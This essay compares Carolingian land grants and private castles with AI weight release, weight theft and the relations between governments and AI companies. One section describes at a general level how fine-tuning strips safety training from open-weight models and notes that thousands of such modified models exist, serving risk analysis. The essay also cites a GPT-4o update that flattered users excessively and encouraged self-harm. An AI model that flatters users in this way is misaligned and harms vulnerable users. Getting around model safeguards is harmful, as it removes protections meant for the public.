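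## Grants that could not be taken back

The kings who competed for those magnates' support rewarded them mainly with land and offices. Land was much harder to withdraw than money, because a king could simply withhold the next year's silver, but to take back an estate he had to evict a holder who could spend its rents on resisting him.

Suppose a king has a hundred estates, each of which supports five horsemen, and he grants them out ten at a time. Each recipient can then field fifty men. After two grants the king still has four hundred men of his own and can easily evict either recipient. After eight he has a hundred, and any two recipients together can match him. While everyone serves, the army is still five hundred strong, so he may not notice the change. But he has only twenty estates left to grant, and he can get more only from people who can now fight back.

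This imaginary king never recovers an estate. The Carolingians often did.

### How benefices passed to sons

Some early grants came with an end date. In 743 Charlemagne's uncle Carloman needed land for his soldiers and took it from the churches "for a time". Fordham's *Fiefs and Jurisdiction*, a collection of translated documents, includes his order. Each holder had to pay the church twelve pence a year per farm, and the land went back to the church when he died, but the ruler could have the grant renewed if he still needed the land. Carloman's stated reason was the threat of war on the frontiers, which seldom ended for long, so the exception could cover almost any case.

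Kings originally appointed their counts. Devereaux explains in *Teaching Paradox, Crusader Kings III, Part IIa*, an essay on how a strategy game portrays the Middle Ages, that the Carolingians conquered a vast territory but never took over a working bureaucracy, so they asked landed aristocrats to govern it. Lößlein (2019), in *Royal Power in the Late Carolingian Age*, points out that a count did the job largely with his own wealth and connections. Kings therefore often had to choose a man who was already powerful in the district, and when a count died, the best candidate was often his son.

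Families had wanted to keep these offices long before the Carolingians. Montesquieu, in *Theory of the Feudal Laws among the Franks*, tells of a sixth-century count of Auxerre who sent his son to the king with money to buy another term. The son used the money to buy the office for himself.

The estate of Neuilly shows how unsettled such holdings could be. Archbishop Hincmar of Reims wrote down its history in 876, which Charles West has translated in *About the Estate of Neuilly* (2025). A king gave Neuilly to the church of Reims in 771, but Charlemagne later granted it as a benefice to a Saxon named Anscher, who paid the church its dues until he died. Louis the Pious then gave it to Donatus, who deserted to Louis's rebellious son Lothar in 834. After Louis won, he took Neuilly and the county of Melun from Donatus and gave them to Charlemagne's old doorkeeper.

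After Louis and the doorkeeper died, Charles the Bald gave Neuilly back to Donatus, and later to Donatus's son. In 858 the family deserted again, this time from Charles, and an assembly judged that they should forfeit everything. Charles restored the estate to Reims in 871. While he was in Italy in 875, the sons of Donatus persuaded the queen and the king's son to assign it to them. When Charles came home the next year, he sent envoys to reverse the grant.

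Donatus's family held and lost Neuilly three times in about sixty years. Hincmar was a claimant, so he had good reason to stress that laymen had no lasting right to the place, but he would have had little reason to invent so many changes of holder. Most of them came during quarrels within the royal family. He also records that the crown lost land less openly, when Donatus tricked the emperor into signing a charter that turned some of the estate's farms from a benefice into Donatus's own property. Charles was still trying to recover land of this kind forty years after the first confiscation.

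Kings also removed or transferred counts. In 865 Charles gave Anjou to his son and compensated Robert the Strong, who had held it, with Auxerre and Nevers, according to the charters and annals quoted by The Henry Project, a genealogical study. Three years later Charles tried to give the county of Bourges to a man named Acfrid while its count, Gerard, still held it. Gerard's men trapped Acfrid in a fortified house, set fire to it, beheaded him and threw his body into the flames. Charles responded by ravaging the district. He had the right to replace a count, but doing so could start a war.

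At Koblenz in 860, Charles pardoned the magnates who had gone over to his brother Louis the German two years before. *The Summit of Koblenz, June 860*, from Earlier medieval history, gives his speech in English. He let the deserters have the land they had inherited and the land that "our lord", most likely his father, had given them. He reserved the decision about offices and anything he had granted them himself. This suggests that a grant could become more secure when the king who made it died, because his successor treated it much like an inheritance.

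Lößlein gives reasons for doubting that kings steadily lost power. Under an agreement of 843, a king could take back a county if he could claim that its holder had failed in his duties, though his ability to enforce this varied from case to case. The evidence about royal land is also lopsided. Almost all of it comes from charters in which kings gave land away, whereas confiscations, inheritances and purchases seldom produced a charter. Much of the land kings gave away was also far from their main estates, where they would have had trouble controlling it anyway.

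According to Lößlein, the great families' view of themselves did change late in the ninth century. They began to base their standing on family tradition and property instead of royal service, and to credit their power to God instead of the king, so a count who believed this would regard the loss of his county as theft.

### What Charles the Bald ordered at Quierzy

In June 877 Charles, by then emperor, was about to take an army to Italy. He was in poor health, his brother had invaded the last time he went, and his sons had rebelled before. At an assembly at Quierzy, north-east of Paris, he issued instructions for his absence, including one about counties.

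If a count died while his son was away with the emperor Charles, Charles's son Louis was to choose a close relative to run the county with its officials and the bishop until Charles heard the news and could give the son his father's honours. If the son was a child, he was to look after the county with the officials and the bishop until then. If there was no son, Louis was to choose a caretaker, who must not take offence if Charles gave the county to somebody else. Charles applied the same rule to his own vassals and told bishops, abbots and counts to do likewise with theirs.

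Fordham's headnote still presents this as official recognition that counties were hereditary, a reading that Lößlein traces to Montesquieu. Lößlein argues that the clause instead confirms the emperor's right to control the succession, because every version of it ends with him deciding who gets the county. The clause also did not introduce a new custom, since sons had long commonly succeeded their fathers.

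Gravel (2012), in *Of Palaces, Hunts, and Pork Roast*, adds that these were precautions for one campaign. Charles died on the way home that October. Hincmar mentioned the document twice afterwards, and a coronation text of 882 quoted it briefly. There is no further record of it until 1623, when an editor printed it from a single manuscript, now lost. The closing chapters list the palaces where Louis must not stay and the forests where he must not hunt, and order a certain Adelelm to count the pigs and wild animals Louis took. These read like a suspicious father's instructions, so the document was probably not meant to found a system of property law.

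The clause is still good evidence of what people expected. Charles assumed that the son of a count who served him would normally get the county, and he seems to have thought it wise to reassure men about to follow him across the Alps. Inheritance grew out of many such expectations, so it is hard to say when a king could last have stopped it.

### From hosted access to stolen weights

When an AI developer decides how customers will get its model, it faces a choice similar to a ruler's choice between paying followers in silver and granting them land. It can sell access, which ends when the developer stops supplying it, or hand over the weights, which keep working whatever the developer does.

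| Form of access | Can the developer withdraw it? | Can it update the model? | Can it inspect the use? | What it loses for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes, for one user or for all | Yes | Yes | Answers it has already given |
| Licensed copy on a customer's machines | By contract, or with a technical lock | If the customer installs the update | If the customer agrees | Sole possession of the weights |
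| Published weights | No | Only for users who choose to switch | Only where copies or results turn up in public | Any chance of recall, and any full list of holders |
| Stolen weights | Only by recovering every copy | No | No | The same, perhaps without knowing it |

A developer can correct mistakes in a hosted model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

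The right to cut off a hosted model can still weaken with time. If a hospital or a ministry has rebuilt its work around the model, losing access may do so much damage that the developer hardly dares to cut it off, or a government forbids it. This is probably the closest AI comes to the slow medieval drift in which the king kept a right that became too hard to use. The developer is still in a much better position than the king. Gerard kept his soldiers after Charles gave away his county, but a customer who loses access to the model also loses the means of resisting.

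A licensed copy on the customer's own machines is the closest match to a benefice. The developer knows who holds the copy and has a legal claim to get it back, but the customer has physical possession. Recovering it then depends on the courts and the customer's honesty, unless the developer can build in a lock.

Casper and colleagues examine three kinds of lock, which they see mainly as steps towards full release. A developer could tie the model to certified secure chips, but this hardware is specialised and may be too expensive for smaller developers. It could keep some of the model's layers on its own server, but constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing portion if it is small. It could also encrypt the model so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it, but current methods are practical only for models with tens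 of millions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and gpt-oss-120b is thousands of times larger.

Published weights often come with a licence too, but it gives the developer little practical power. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. Unlike a king who wanted Neuilly back, a developer may not even know where all the copies of its weights are.

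Theft is worse than publication in one respect. A developer that plans to publish a model can test it first and leave dangerous material out of its training, but the developer of a stolen model may have relied on filters running on its own servers. Theft may be safer in another respect, because a thief who has gone to great trouble for a secret advantage has a reason not to share it. A stolen model might therefore have one new holder where a published one has millions, though that holder could well be a hostile state.

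### Which safeguards survive release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can include a filter that blocks harmful requests, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off. Training the model to refuse works only slightly better. Attackers usually undo this training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, have been enough to undo standard safety training. The best defences added after the main training withstand several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

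Many people deliberately remove safeguards from models. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk in late 2025, Casper said that a search of Hugging Face had found some 7,000 models modified in this way. That figure doesn't show how many people use those models or what for. The harm is already clear in one area, because modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Özcan and colleagues point out that safeguards can also fail by accident, when a well-meaning user fine-tunes a model for some ordinary purpose and standard tests miss the damage.

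The most durable protection so far is to filter dangerous material, such as hazardous biology, out of the training data, so that the finished model has no such knowledge for an attacker to unlock. Casper says this made models about ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods did, and in one experiment the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general habits such as refusing harmful requests, and nobody yet knows whether it can separate knowledge of how to attack computer systems from knowledge of how to defend them.

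It has two other weaknesses. A model with no knowledge of biological weapons can still answer questions about them if the user supplies a textbook or a scientific paper. An attacker who can find suitable training examples might also need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to overcome the safeguards of a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues therefore expect safeguards, at best, to make tampering take more work.

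Developers can also mark the weights so that researchers can recognise a copy, and statistical tests can show whether one model descends from another. These methods may help to establish where a harmful model came from, but they don't stop it from running.

Testing before release is unusually important because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Testers need to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release.

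### The case for publishing weights

Casper spends much of his time on the dangers of open-weight models but thinks their benefits are hard to overstate. These models spread power and influence more widely, and they let people outside the big companies study how advanced models work. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, independent researchers could do safety work on a system close to the frontier without asking anyone's permission.

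The economic evidence is weaker. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2 percent to national income, and a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. They acknowledge that few studies have measured the effect of advanced open-weight models. Ordinary open-source software is an imperfect guide to these models, because it rarely gives its users a dangerous ability they lacked before.

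A stronger argument is that permanence is useful to whoever holds the copy. A business or school that builds on downloaded weights doesn't have to worry that the supplier will raise the price, change the model or close the account. Lords similarly had more reason to invest in their estates once they felt sure of keeping them. People who fear one overly powerful company or government more than many small abusers will also see it as a benefit that a model can't be recalled.

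How persuasive this is depends on what the model can do. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating that as proof of safety. For a model that can draft letters and write routine code, the advantages of openness seem to me far larger than the risks. I would not say the same of a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because one bad user in a million might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

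### How free developers are to refuse

Kings had some income from tolls, markets and minting, and from plunder in good years, but not enough to support a government without granting land. A developer can charge for access to a model it hosts and keep control of it, as the leading American companies do with their best systems. If it publishes a model's weights, it gives up exclusivity but keeps its own copy. Developers therefore have much more choice about publishing weights than kings had about granting benefices.

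The developer with the best model has the most freedom to choose whether to release its weights. A company with the second-best model may struggle to sell access to it, and giving the weights away can be its best chance of winning users. If four of five developers have already released models of similar ability, the fifth also prevents very little misuse by withholding its own, and it loses whatever users it might have gained. A developer that expects the other four to release their models can reason the same way before any of them does.

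Governments add to the pressure to release open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues report that by mid-2025 a senior White House adviser's public statement suggested growing support for making the United States a world leader in such models. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing the specific risks of advanced models. A state that wants other countries to build on its technology has a reason to offer them models they can keep, which is much the same kind of offer that Lothar's messengers made to the holders of benefices in 840.

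Customers also want independence. A foreign ministry that relies on a hosted American model has to consider that the company, or Washington, might cut it off. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that even a powerful customer may resent a supplier's conditions. Better locks on licensed copies would not solve this, because such a customer wants to escape the developer's power to switch off its copy. A supplier that insists on keeping that power can lose the contract to a rival that gives it up.

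Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release models in tiers, widening access only after they have shown that the risks are manageable. This would leave the irreversible step until last. But there is no common standard, so one company can release, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous. The proposal would work only if the main developers, and probably their governments, all followed it.

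At Koblenz, the Carolingian kings promised not to shelter men who fled from one another's justice, and Louis the German swore to help Charles keep his kingdom. In 875, while Charles was away in Italy, Louis invaded again. When Charles came home, he repaired some of the damage and recovered Neuilly. By contrast, if one AI developer broke an agreement to restrict the release of model weights, the others could punish it but could not recover the weights.

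## Castles and the bargain between king and lords

Charles the Bald could recover an estate such as Neuilly by sending envoys with an order, but a holder with a castle could refuse to let them in. The king then had to bring an army, feed it outside the walls for weeks or months, and find lords willing to help him. Most lords had castles too, so they had little desire to see him get better at capturing them.

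### Raiders and local defence

The usual explanation of castles starts with raids by Vikings, who attacked western Europe more heavily after about 800, and by Magyar horsemen, who later rode in from the Hungarian plain. *Castles* (Desierto and Koyama, 2026) describes how longships let raiders choose where to land and carried them far up the rivers, while the king's one field army could not be everywhere. A nearby castle could delay raiders, stop them from plundering the land around it, and give a larger force time to gather. Its commander had to be on the spot and free to act without orders. The same walls let him keep the king out, and they remained after the Viking raids ended.

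Castles multiplied fastest after the raids had ended, which doesn't fit well with the idea that lords built them to defend against raiders. According to *Getting a glimpse of the origins of castles* (2022), a historian's blog post, lords in Provence built about a hundred castles in the century after 930, or about one a year, while lords in the Auvergne and the Limousin built more than 150 between 970 and 1020, or about three a year. Anjou had its busiest period in the first third of the eleventh century, when Count Fulk Nerra was fighting the count of Blois and had no Vikings to fear. Excavation also supports a late start. *Mottes castrales en Provence*, a survey of more than sixty early castles on mounds, dates the first of them to the late tenth century. These were plain houses on high ground that cost little to build, and real fortresses followed from about 1000.

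England and Germany faced similar raiders, but their kings led the building of defences. Alfred of Wessex and his successors built a network of fortified towns, or burhs, and kept them under royal officials. In Germany, King Henry the Fowler supervised the building of fortresses against the Magyars in the 920s. Both kingdoms grew stronger while France broke up. The contrast is less sharp than it once looked, because archaeologists have found English manor houses from around 1000 with ditches and ramparts. Still, raids gave everyone a reason to build fortifications but did not determine who would own them.

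People had been digging ditches and raising earth banks and palisades since prehistory, so castles required no new invention. A castle gave its lord the greatest advantage when his neighbours had none. Hariulf, a monk in Picardy, wrote that Hugh of Abbeville rose above his peers because not all of them had castles: "he could do what he liked without fear". Once many lords had castles, destroying them was dangerous. In 1038 the archbishop of Bourges raised a militia of free peasants to destroy castles in Berry, and the local lords sent mounted knights who slaughtered the militia.

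### What Charles the Bald banned in 864

Charles the Bald tried to organise defence from the centre. In 862 he summoned the leading men of his kingdom to Pîtres, on the Seine, with workers and carts to block the river against ships. *Pont-de-l'Arche or Pitres?*, a study of the site, notes that the Vikings left the Seine in 866 and that a similar barrier closed the Loire a few years later. The work needed labour from a wide area, and in 869 Charles demanded one worker for every hundred households on church estates, according to *Charles the Bald and the small free farmers, 862-869* (2014).

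At an assembly at Pîtres in June 864, Charles the Bald issued a long edict on coinage, justice and defence. A postscript said that people who had built castles, walls or palisades without his permission were causing "many difficulties and robberies". It gave his officials about five weeks to pull these down, and any count who failed to do so would lose his office. For a long time historians took this as proof that the king had a monopoly on fortification. On that reading, Charles was strong enough to enforce the monopoly, and private castles spread because his heirs were not.

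Simon MacLean (2020), in *The Edict of Pîtres, Carolingian Defence Against the Vikings*, argues that this story has serious problems. As *Getting a glimpse of the origins of castles* summarises the case, no other ninth-century source has a Carolingian king claiming such a monopoly, and no later ruler claimed one until near the end of the twelfth century. MacLean thinks Charles wanted workers, because officials were using peasants he needed on the river to build palisades around their own houses. Charles also does not appear to have been enforcing an established right. He had to threaten people with divine punishment to get his fortified bridge finished, and he cited foreign custom and a Roman law code to justify making peasants work on public defences because he had no earlier Frankish decree to cite.

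MacLean also found a circular argument in how scholars interpreted the archaeology. Excavators have dated many fortified sites in northern and western France to the ninth century. Scholars assumed these were royal, reasoning that Charles would have demolished any private ones, and then used the lack of private castles as evidence that his ban had worked.

Frankish writers seldom mention castles at home, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because Franks thought of hiding behind walls as something their enemies did. In a later essay, *Frontiers and fortifications in the Carolingian imperial imagination* (2024), MacLean counted the words for places in the royal annals for 741 to 829. The annalists used words for residences and words for fortifications more than fifty times each. With one exception in each group, the residences were in the Frankish heartland and the fortifications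 were on the frontier or beyond it. When Charlemagne spent Christmas at a Saxon stronghold, the annalists called it a *villa*.

David Bachrach, an American military historian, argued instead in 2026 that kings had never tried to control small fortifications, which Roman law had allowed, and cared only about large ones. A mortared-stone fortress could take from several hundred thousand to more than a million days of labour. Only the king, or someone acting for him, could order that many people to work. The first landlord known to have had the power to make even its own tenants do so was the church of Trier, in 1036. Bachrach's argument is persuasive for Germany, which supplies most of his evidence. His claim that Charles's edict had nothing to do with small defences is harder to accept, because its list included palisades.

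If either MacLean or Bachrach is right, Charles's heirs had no general castle licensing system to lose. A government that wants to ban private strongholds of AI before they spread therefore can't cite Charles as a ruler whose ban worked until his heirs neglected it.

### A coalition without a court

Kings, some of them powerful, coexisted with private castles for centuries. In an earlier article, *Feudal political economy* (2024), Desierto and Koyama use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to explain how a realm can hold together when every lord has his own land and soldiers and no court can enforce a promise.

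One lord who wants to rule the rest approaches them one at a time and asks each to commit everything he has, including land and soldiers, to a common pool. In return, each lord gets a fixed share of the pool for as long as he stays. Every lord has a minimum share below which he would rather be independent, however rich the coalition is. The article gives the example of the Welsh princes who turned down generous English terms. The minimums of all the lords in a realm cannot add up to more than the whole pool. The ruler has no reason to give anyone more than his minimum, so he gives each lord that and keeps the rest. If the pool is worth E after the costs of any fighting, a lord with share α receives αE, and the ruler receives (1 − Σα)E, where Σα is the sum of the lords' shares.

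Nothing binds either side to this promise. The ruler can cut a lord's share, and a lord can rebel and take back as much of his contribution as he can hold. Desierto and Koyama call a resource appropriable if the ruler keeps it when the lord who contributed it rebels. Open farmland is highly appropriable, but a castle and the land it protects are not. Soldiers are often hard to appropriate too, because they tend to follow their own lord when he rebels.

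If a lord refuses to join, the ruler can try to conquer him, but only with the support of existing members whom the article calls an approval committee. They pay for the war out of their own resources, and the war fails if even one of them rebels. The ruler can choose a committee that will stay loyal, but he sometimes prefers to let some members rebel because he then no longer has to pay their shares. Each approach to a new lord therefore has four possible results.

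| | The lord accepts | The lord fights |
|---|---|---|
| The committee stays loyal | He joins peacefully | The ruler conquers him and he joins, after both sides have paid for a war |
| Some of the committee rebel | He joins as the rebels leave | He stays independent, and the rebels leave too |

The lord's decision comes down to a comparison of two incomes over time. Suppose that lord 2 gets the first offer from ruler 1. Let e₁, e₂ and so on stand for what each of them owns, and let δ, a number below one, measure how much a lord values next year's income compared with this year's. If he joins and everybody stays loyal, he expects

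e₂ + δα(e₁ + e₂) + δ²α(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) + …

with the pool growing as more lords come in. If he fights and keeps his independence, he expects

e₂ + δ(e₂ − c₂) + δ²e₂ + …

where c₂ is the cost of one war. A large coalition with many members to come makes the first sum bigger, while a lord who fights cheaply loses less by choosing the second.

The game repeats indefinitely, and the ruler makes a similar comparison each time. If he always does better by keeping everyone loyal, the whole realm ends up in one coalition, by agreement or by conquest; otherwise it stays fragmented. In one form of fragmentation, every lord joins but there is always a risk that some will rebel, and in another, nobody joins.

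Unity is more likely when the lords have large resources, since there is more to share. It is also more likely when the weakest lord is a fairly good fighter, because a ruler who finds it worthwhile to share with him will also share with every stronger lord. Surprisingly, unity is less likely in the model when the ruler can easily hold on to his lords' wealth. A lord who can take little with him is a small loss, so the ruler breaks his promise and lets him rebel. The ruler has more reason to keep his promise to a lord who could leave with a castle and a valley full of farms.

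The same property has the opposite effect when a lord is deciding whether to join, because he is more willing to enter a coalition whose wealth other members cannot easily take when they leave. Appropriable wealth thus makes each alliance easier to start but the whole set of alliances harder to keep. In the formal result for the ruler's own wealth, appropriability reduces the chance of unity only over part of the range.

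### An illustration with five barons

*Castles* applies this reasoning to fortifications in a simpler version of the model. A king recruits barons one after another. Each newcomer's share has to come from somewhere, so the king either pays it himself or takes it from a baron who joined earlier, who then rebels for a year and withdraws what his castle protects. Later years turn out the same for the king whichever he does, so he looks only at the current one. If the newcomer joins without a fight, and the king takes one earlier baron's whole share, he does better by keeping his promises when

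(1 − Σσ)E ≥ (1 − Σσ + σᵢ)(E − cᵢ).

Here σᵢ is the share promised to the baron he might rob, and cᵢ is the value of that baron's castle and everything it protects. Σσ is the sum of all the shares he has promised, including the newcomer's, and E is the pool with the newcomer's contribution added.

The following hypothetical numbers illustrate that condition. Four barons have each contributed 20 to a pool of 80, and the king has promised each of them 10 percent. He keeps the other 60 percent, or 48. A fifth baron now offers another 20 and wants 10 percent as well. If the king gives him that from his own share, he keeps 50 percent of a pool of 100, or 50. If he takes it from an earlier baron instead, he still keeps 60 percent, but of a smaller pool.

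| Value the robbed baron's castle protects | Pool after he rebels | King's income if he robs him | King's income if he keeps his word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 54 | 50 |
| 15 | 85 | 51 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 48 | 50 |

If the castle protects less than about 16.7, the king gains by cheating, and a rebellion follows. If it protects more, he keeps his promise out of self-interest, and the fifth baron, who can work this out too, has a reason to trust him. Desierto and Koyama say that private castles strengthened kings in this sense. When no constitution or independent court could hold a king to his word, his promises were more believable if his barons could hurt him.

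The same numbers show a weakness in the model. Each baron puts in 20 and gets back 10. If his castle protects all 20, he is better off rebelling than staying in the coalition, and he stays only because barons in the model never rebel unless the king breaks his word. Other numbers give the same result, because under this condition any castle valuable enough to restrain the king protects more than its owner's share is worth. The pool is only the sum of what people bring to it, so lords produce no more together than apart. That leaves out the common defence against raiders, which is supposedly why they needed castles. Real barons presumably stayed for protection, for the king's judgment in their disputes, or because they took their oaths seriously.

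### Unity and command

The political scientists Christoffer Cappelen and Jacob Hariri take the opposite view in a 2022 study, which Desierto and Koyama set out to answer. The study treats the crown's share of a country's castles as a measure of how far the state has monopolised violence. Cappelen and Hariri argue that private castles threatened any ruler who wanted to centralise power, so rulers who were building states banned, captured or demolished them.

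Desierto and Koyama use Cappelen and Hariri's own data to argue against them. Between 1088 and 1500, the royal share of castles showed no overall trend in England, France or Castile. It was about 8 percent in France and 24 percent in England, and never went above 39 percent anywhere. Strong kings such as Philip II of France gave castles away as well as taking them. They did not have to own every fortress because they had a right called rendability, under which a lord had to hand over his castle if his overlord needed it, for instance during an invasion.

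The flat trend shows that medieval kings were not steadily collecting castles, but it doesn't show that private castles made realms more united. A count from England in 1154, with 225 castles held by barons and 49 by the king, is meant to support that claim, but it comes from the end of a civil war in which barons had been building freely. The best statistical evidence is from the English rebellion of 1215, which barons were more likely to join if their relatives held more rebel castles. That fits the claim that castles helped lords resist a king who had already broken his word. But a study of one rebellion can't test the more surprising claim that castles made kings less likely to break their word.

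France is the hardest case. According to Desierto and Koyama, its high proportion of private castles fits its position as the largest feudal realm. Yet lords in the Auvergne and the Limousin together built about three castles a year at a time when the king gave almost no orders that anyone there obeyed. The disagreement is partly over what to measure. In Desierto and Koyama's model, a realm is consolidated when the king keeps his bargains and so nobody rebels, while Cappelen and Hariri look at whether he can make people do what they would rather not. A realm can therefore be fully consolidated in the model even if the king has very little control, as long as he never asks his lords for anything they would refuse.

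For AI, this distinction matters more than the theorem. A government might be on excellent terms with every company that runs powerful systems because it has learned not to give orders they would resist. The companies would then have escaped its direction, even though an observer would find no acts of disobedience.

Desierto and Koyama say that the model fits the years from about 900 to 1300 and does not apply to the Carolingian Empire, where counts were royal officials and much of the army consisted of ordinary free men. So it cannot explain why that empire broke up, only how kings and lords dealt with each other afterwards. It also includes only one would-be ruler at a time, so it cannot represent contests like that of the 840s, when Charles the Bald and his brothers bid for the same magnates and a lord who disliked one king's offer could take another's.

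### When the ruler no longer needs the lords

Castles protect the bargain only while the ruler depends on what the lords contribute. Once a king could pay for his own army and guns with taxes, he lost little when a lord withdrew. Castles then encouraged lords to rebel without giving the king a reason to treat them well, and he could crush them. Desierto and Koyama agree with Cappelen and Hariri about this later period, when rulers set out to destroy private castles.

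The trebuchet, a large stone-throwing engine that arrived at the end of the twelfth century, needed trained engineers and a lot of money, so mostly kings had it. The model in *Feudal political economy* predicts that better siege engines make rebellion more likely, because a king who can take castles more easily is more willing to cheat their owners while he still needs the other lords. King John was the first English king to use trebuchets on a large scale, and in 1215 his barons rebelled. They had many other reasons to rebel, so this one case proves little, but it suggests that the risky time is when a ruler has become strong enough to break his promises but still needs the people he made them to.

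### What shields an AI company from a government

In the AI analogy, a government is the king and a company that builds or runs advanced models is the baron. The question is what the government would still have if the two came into conflict.

Owning its hardware protects a company from eviction by a cloud provider, but does little to protect it from the state. A large data centre doesn't shield its owner the way a castle did. It can't be moved or hidden, it needs a great deal of electricity, and the police can enter with a court order. If the company hasn't encrypted or erased the weights, the government also gets a working model.

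A government could seize an AI company's models and machines much more easily than its staff. The people who know how to train the next model can resign, emigrate or work badly, much as a baron's soldiers might follow him out of the king's army. Competing models improve every few months, so a government that kept the weights but lost the researchers would soon have an outdated system. This protects the company only to the extent that the research still needs those people. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the government could continue it without the staff, and the company would lose its best defence against seizure.

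Putting machines and copies of the weights in another country protects them better, because the government then needs that country's help to reach them. Desierto and Koyama draw a modern parallel with large corporations and very rich people, who keep assets in tax havens where states have trouble seeing or seizing them. This may make a state more careful to keep its promises. But they think hidden wealth does not let its owners restrain a government as castles did, because money in the Cayman Islands gives them no military power and modern states have a near-monopoly on force.

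AI is an awkward case for that argument. A lord could raid from his castle and then retreat inside, so it was useful for both attack and defence. A model that is good at breaking into computers could also do both, unlike a bank balance. But it has to run on machines in some country, and the government there can switch them off. A company that moves abroad to escape one government mostly puts itself within reach of another. States would probably compete for the same companies, which is closer to the 840s than to anything in the model behind that argument.

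Someone running a downloaded AI model at home has a different kind of protection, because no official knows about it. In the model of king and lords, being hidden does not lead to good treatment. A lord gets a fair bargain because the ruler would lose something valuable without him, whereas a government would lose little without one hobbyist. Small operators are therefore likely to stay outside any arrangement between a government and the big companies, even if the companies remain loyal.

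### Defence against fast attacks

Viking raids were hard for kings to handle partly because raiders chose the time and place and could be gone before anyone in the capital heard of the attack. Software attackers can do the same, and AI makes it quicker to find weak points. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, though attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of the flaws.

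In October 2026, researchers who had checked PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Its maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, but word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws first. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, as TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). They did not wait for a government to tell them to. Five days after the fixes, the only known successful attacks were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left open.

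The defence was local in that each organisation had to protect its own machines quickly, but one group of maintainers wrote the repair, and two large companies had supplied the models that found the flaws. Attacks of this kind shift decisions to thousands of system administrators while making them more dependent on a few suppliers. A website running an old copy of PHP needs the next patch from its maintainers, whereas a lord with a ditch and a palisade needed nothing further from the king.

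Local defenders, such as software maintainers, can also fall behind. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public list of its AI-assisted discoveries. Maintainers had fixed 217, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to them. This is an argument for more central help, such as a public service that tests and distributes repairs. Such a service would be closer to Alfred's burhs than to private castles.

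Walls built against raiders also held off the king. Ordinary computer security mostly does not help its owner resist the government. A hospital that patches its servers, for example, is no better able to resist a court order. The comparison becomes closer if defenders decide that they need an AI model running on their own machines, because a hosted one might be slow, refuse to examine hostile code, or go offline in an emergency. A bank or power company could have good reasons to want this, but it would then have a capable system that no developer could switch off or inspect, and it would probably keep that system after the emergency. A government that wants to avoid this needs hosted models that defenders can rely on in a crisis. Banning private copies while the attacks continue would put it in the position Charles was in when he ordered frightened people to take down their palisades in 864.

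### Whether governments need AI companies as kings needed barons

The theorem about castles helps predict what governments will do only if they depend on AI companies roughly as kings depended on barons. In one respect they plainly don't, because a modern government has its own taxes, courts, police and army. On that basis, the model's reversed version should apply, and a government should be able to crush a company that defies it.

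Governments increasingly depend on a handful of firms for the best models for intelligence work, cyber defence and military planning. A government could build its own, but that would take years and many of the people those firms employ. The best test of this dependence so far is the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over the company's two conditions, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government refused both and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security.

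The Pentagon argues that elected governments make the law and answer for how they fight, and that a private supplier should not have a veto over lawful orders. There is also a practical worry that Anthropic can change how its models behave, while a commander who relies on one in a war needs to know that it will not start refusing. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence the models was itself a security risk.

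Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells and on what terms, and that the government was free to buy elsewhere but not to punish the company for asking for those terms. In August, a federal court in California agreed about a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case in October, and in mid-November the ruling against the company still stood. The company's supporters can also argue, much as barons did about their castles, that a government which faces no conditions from any supplier has lost one check on how it uses a dangerous tool.

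In medieval terms, the Pentagon was asking for rendability, the right to enter a castle at will without owning it or discussing the reasons with its owner. Kings generally secured this right by agreeing it with their lords in advance. When Philip II gave a castle to a lord, he required in the grant that the lord return it on request.

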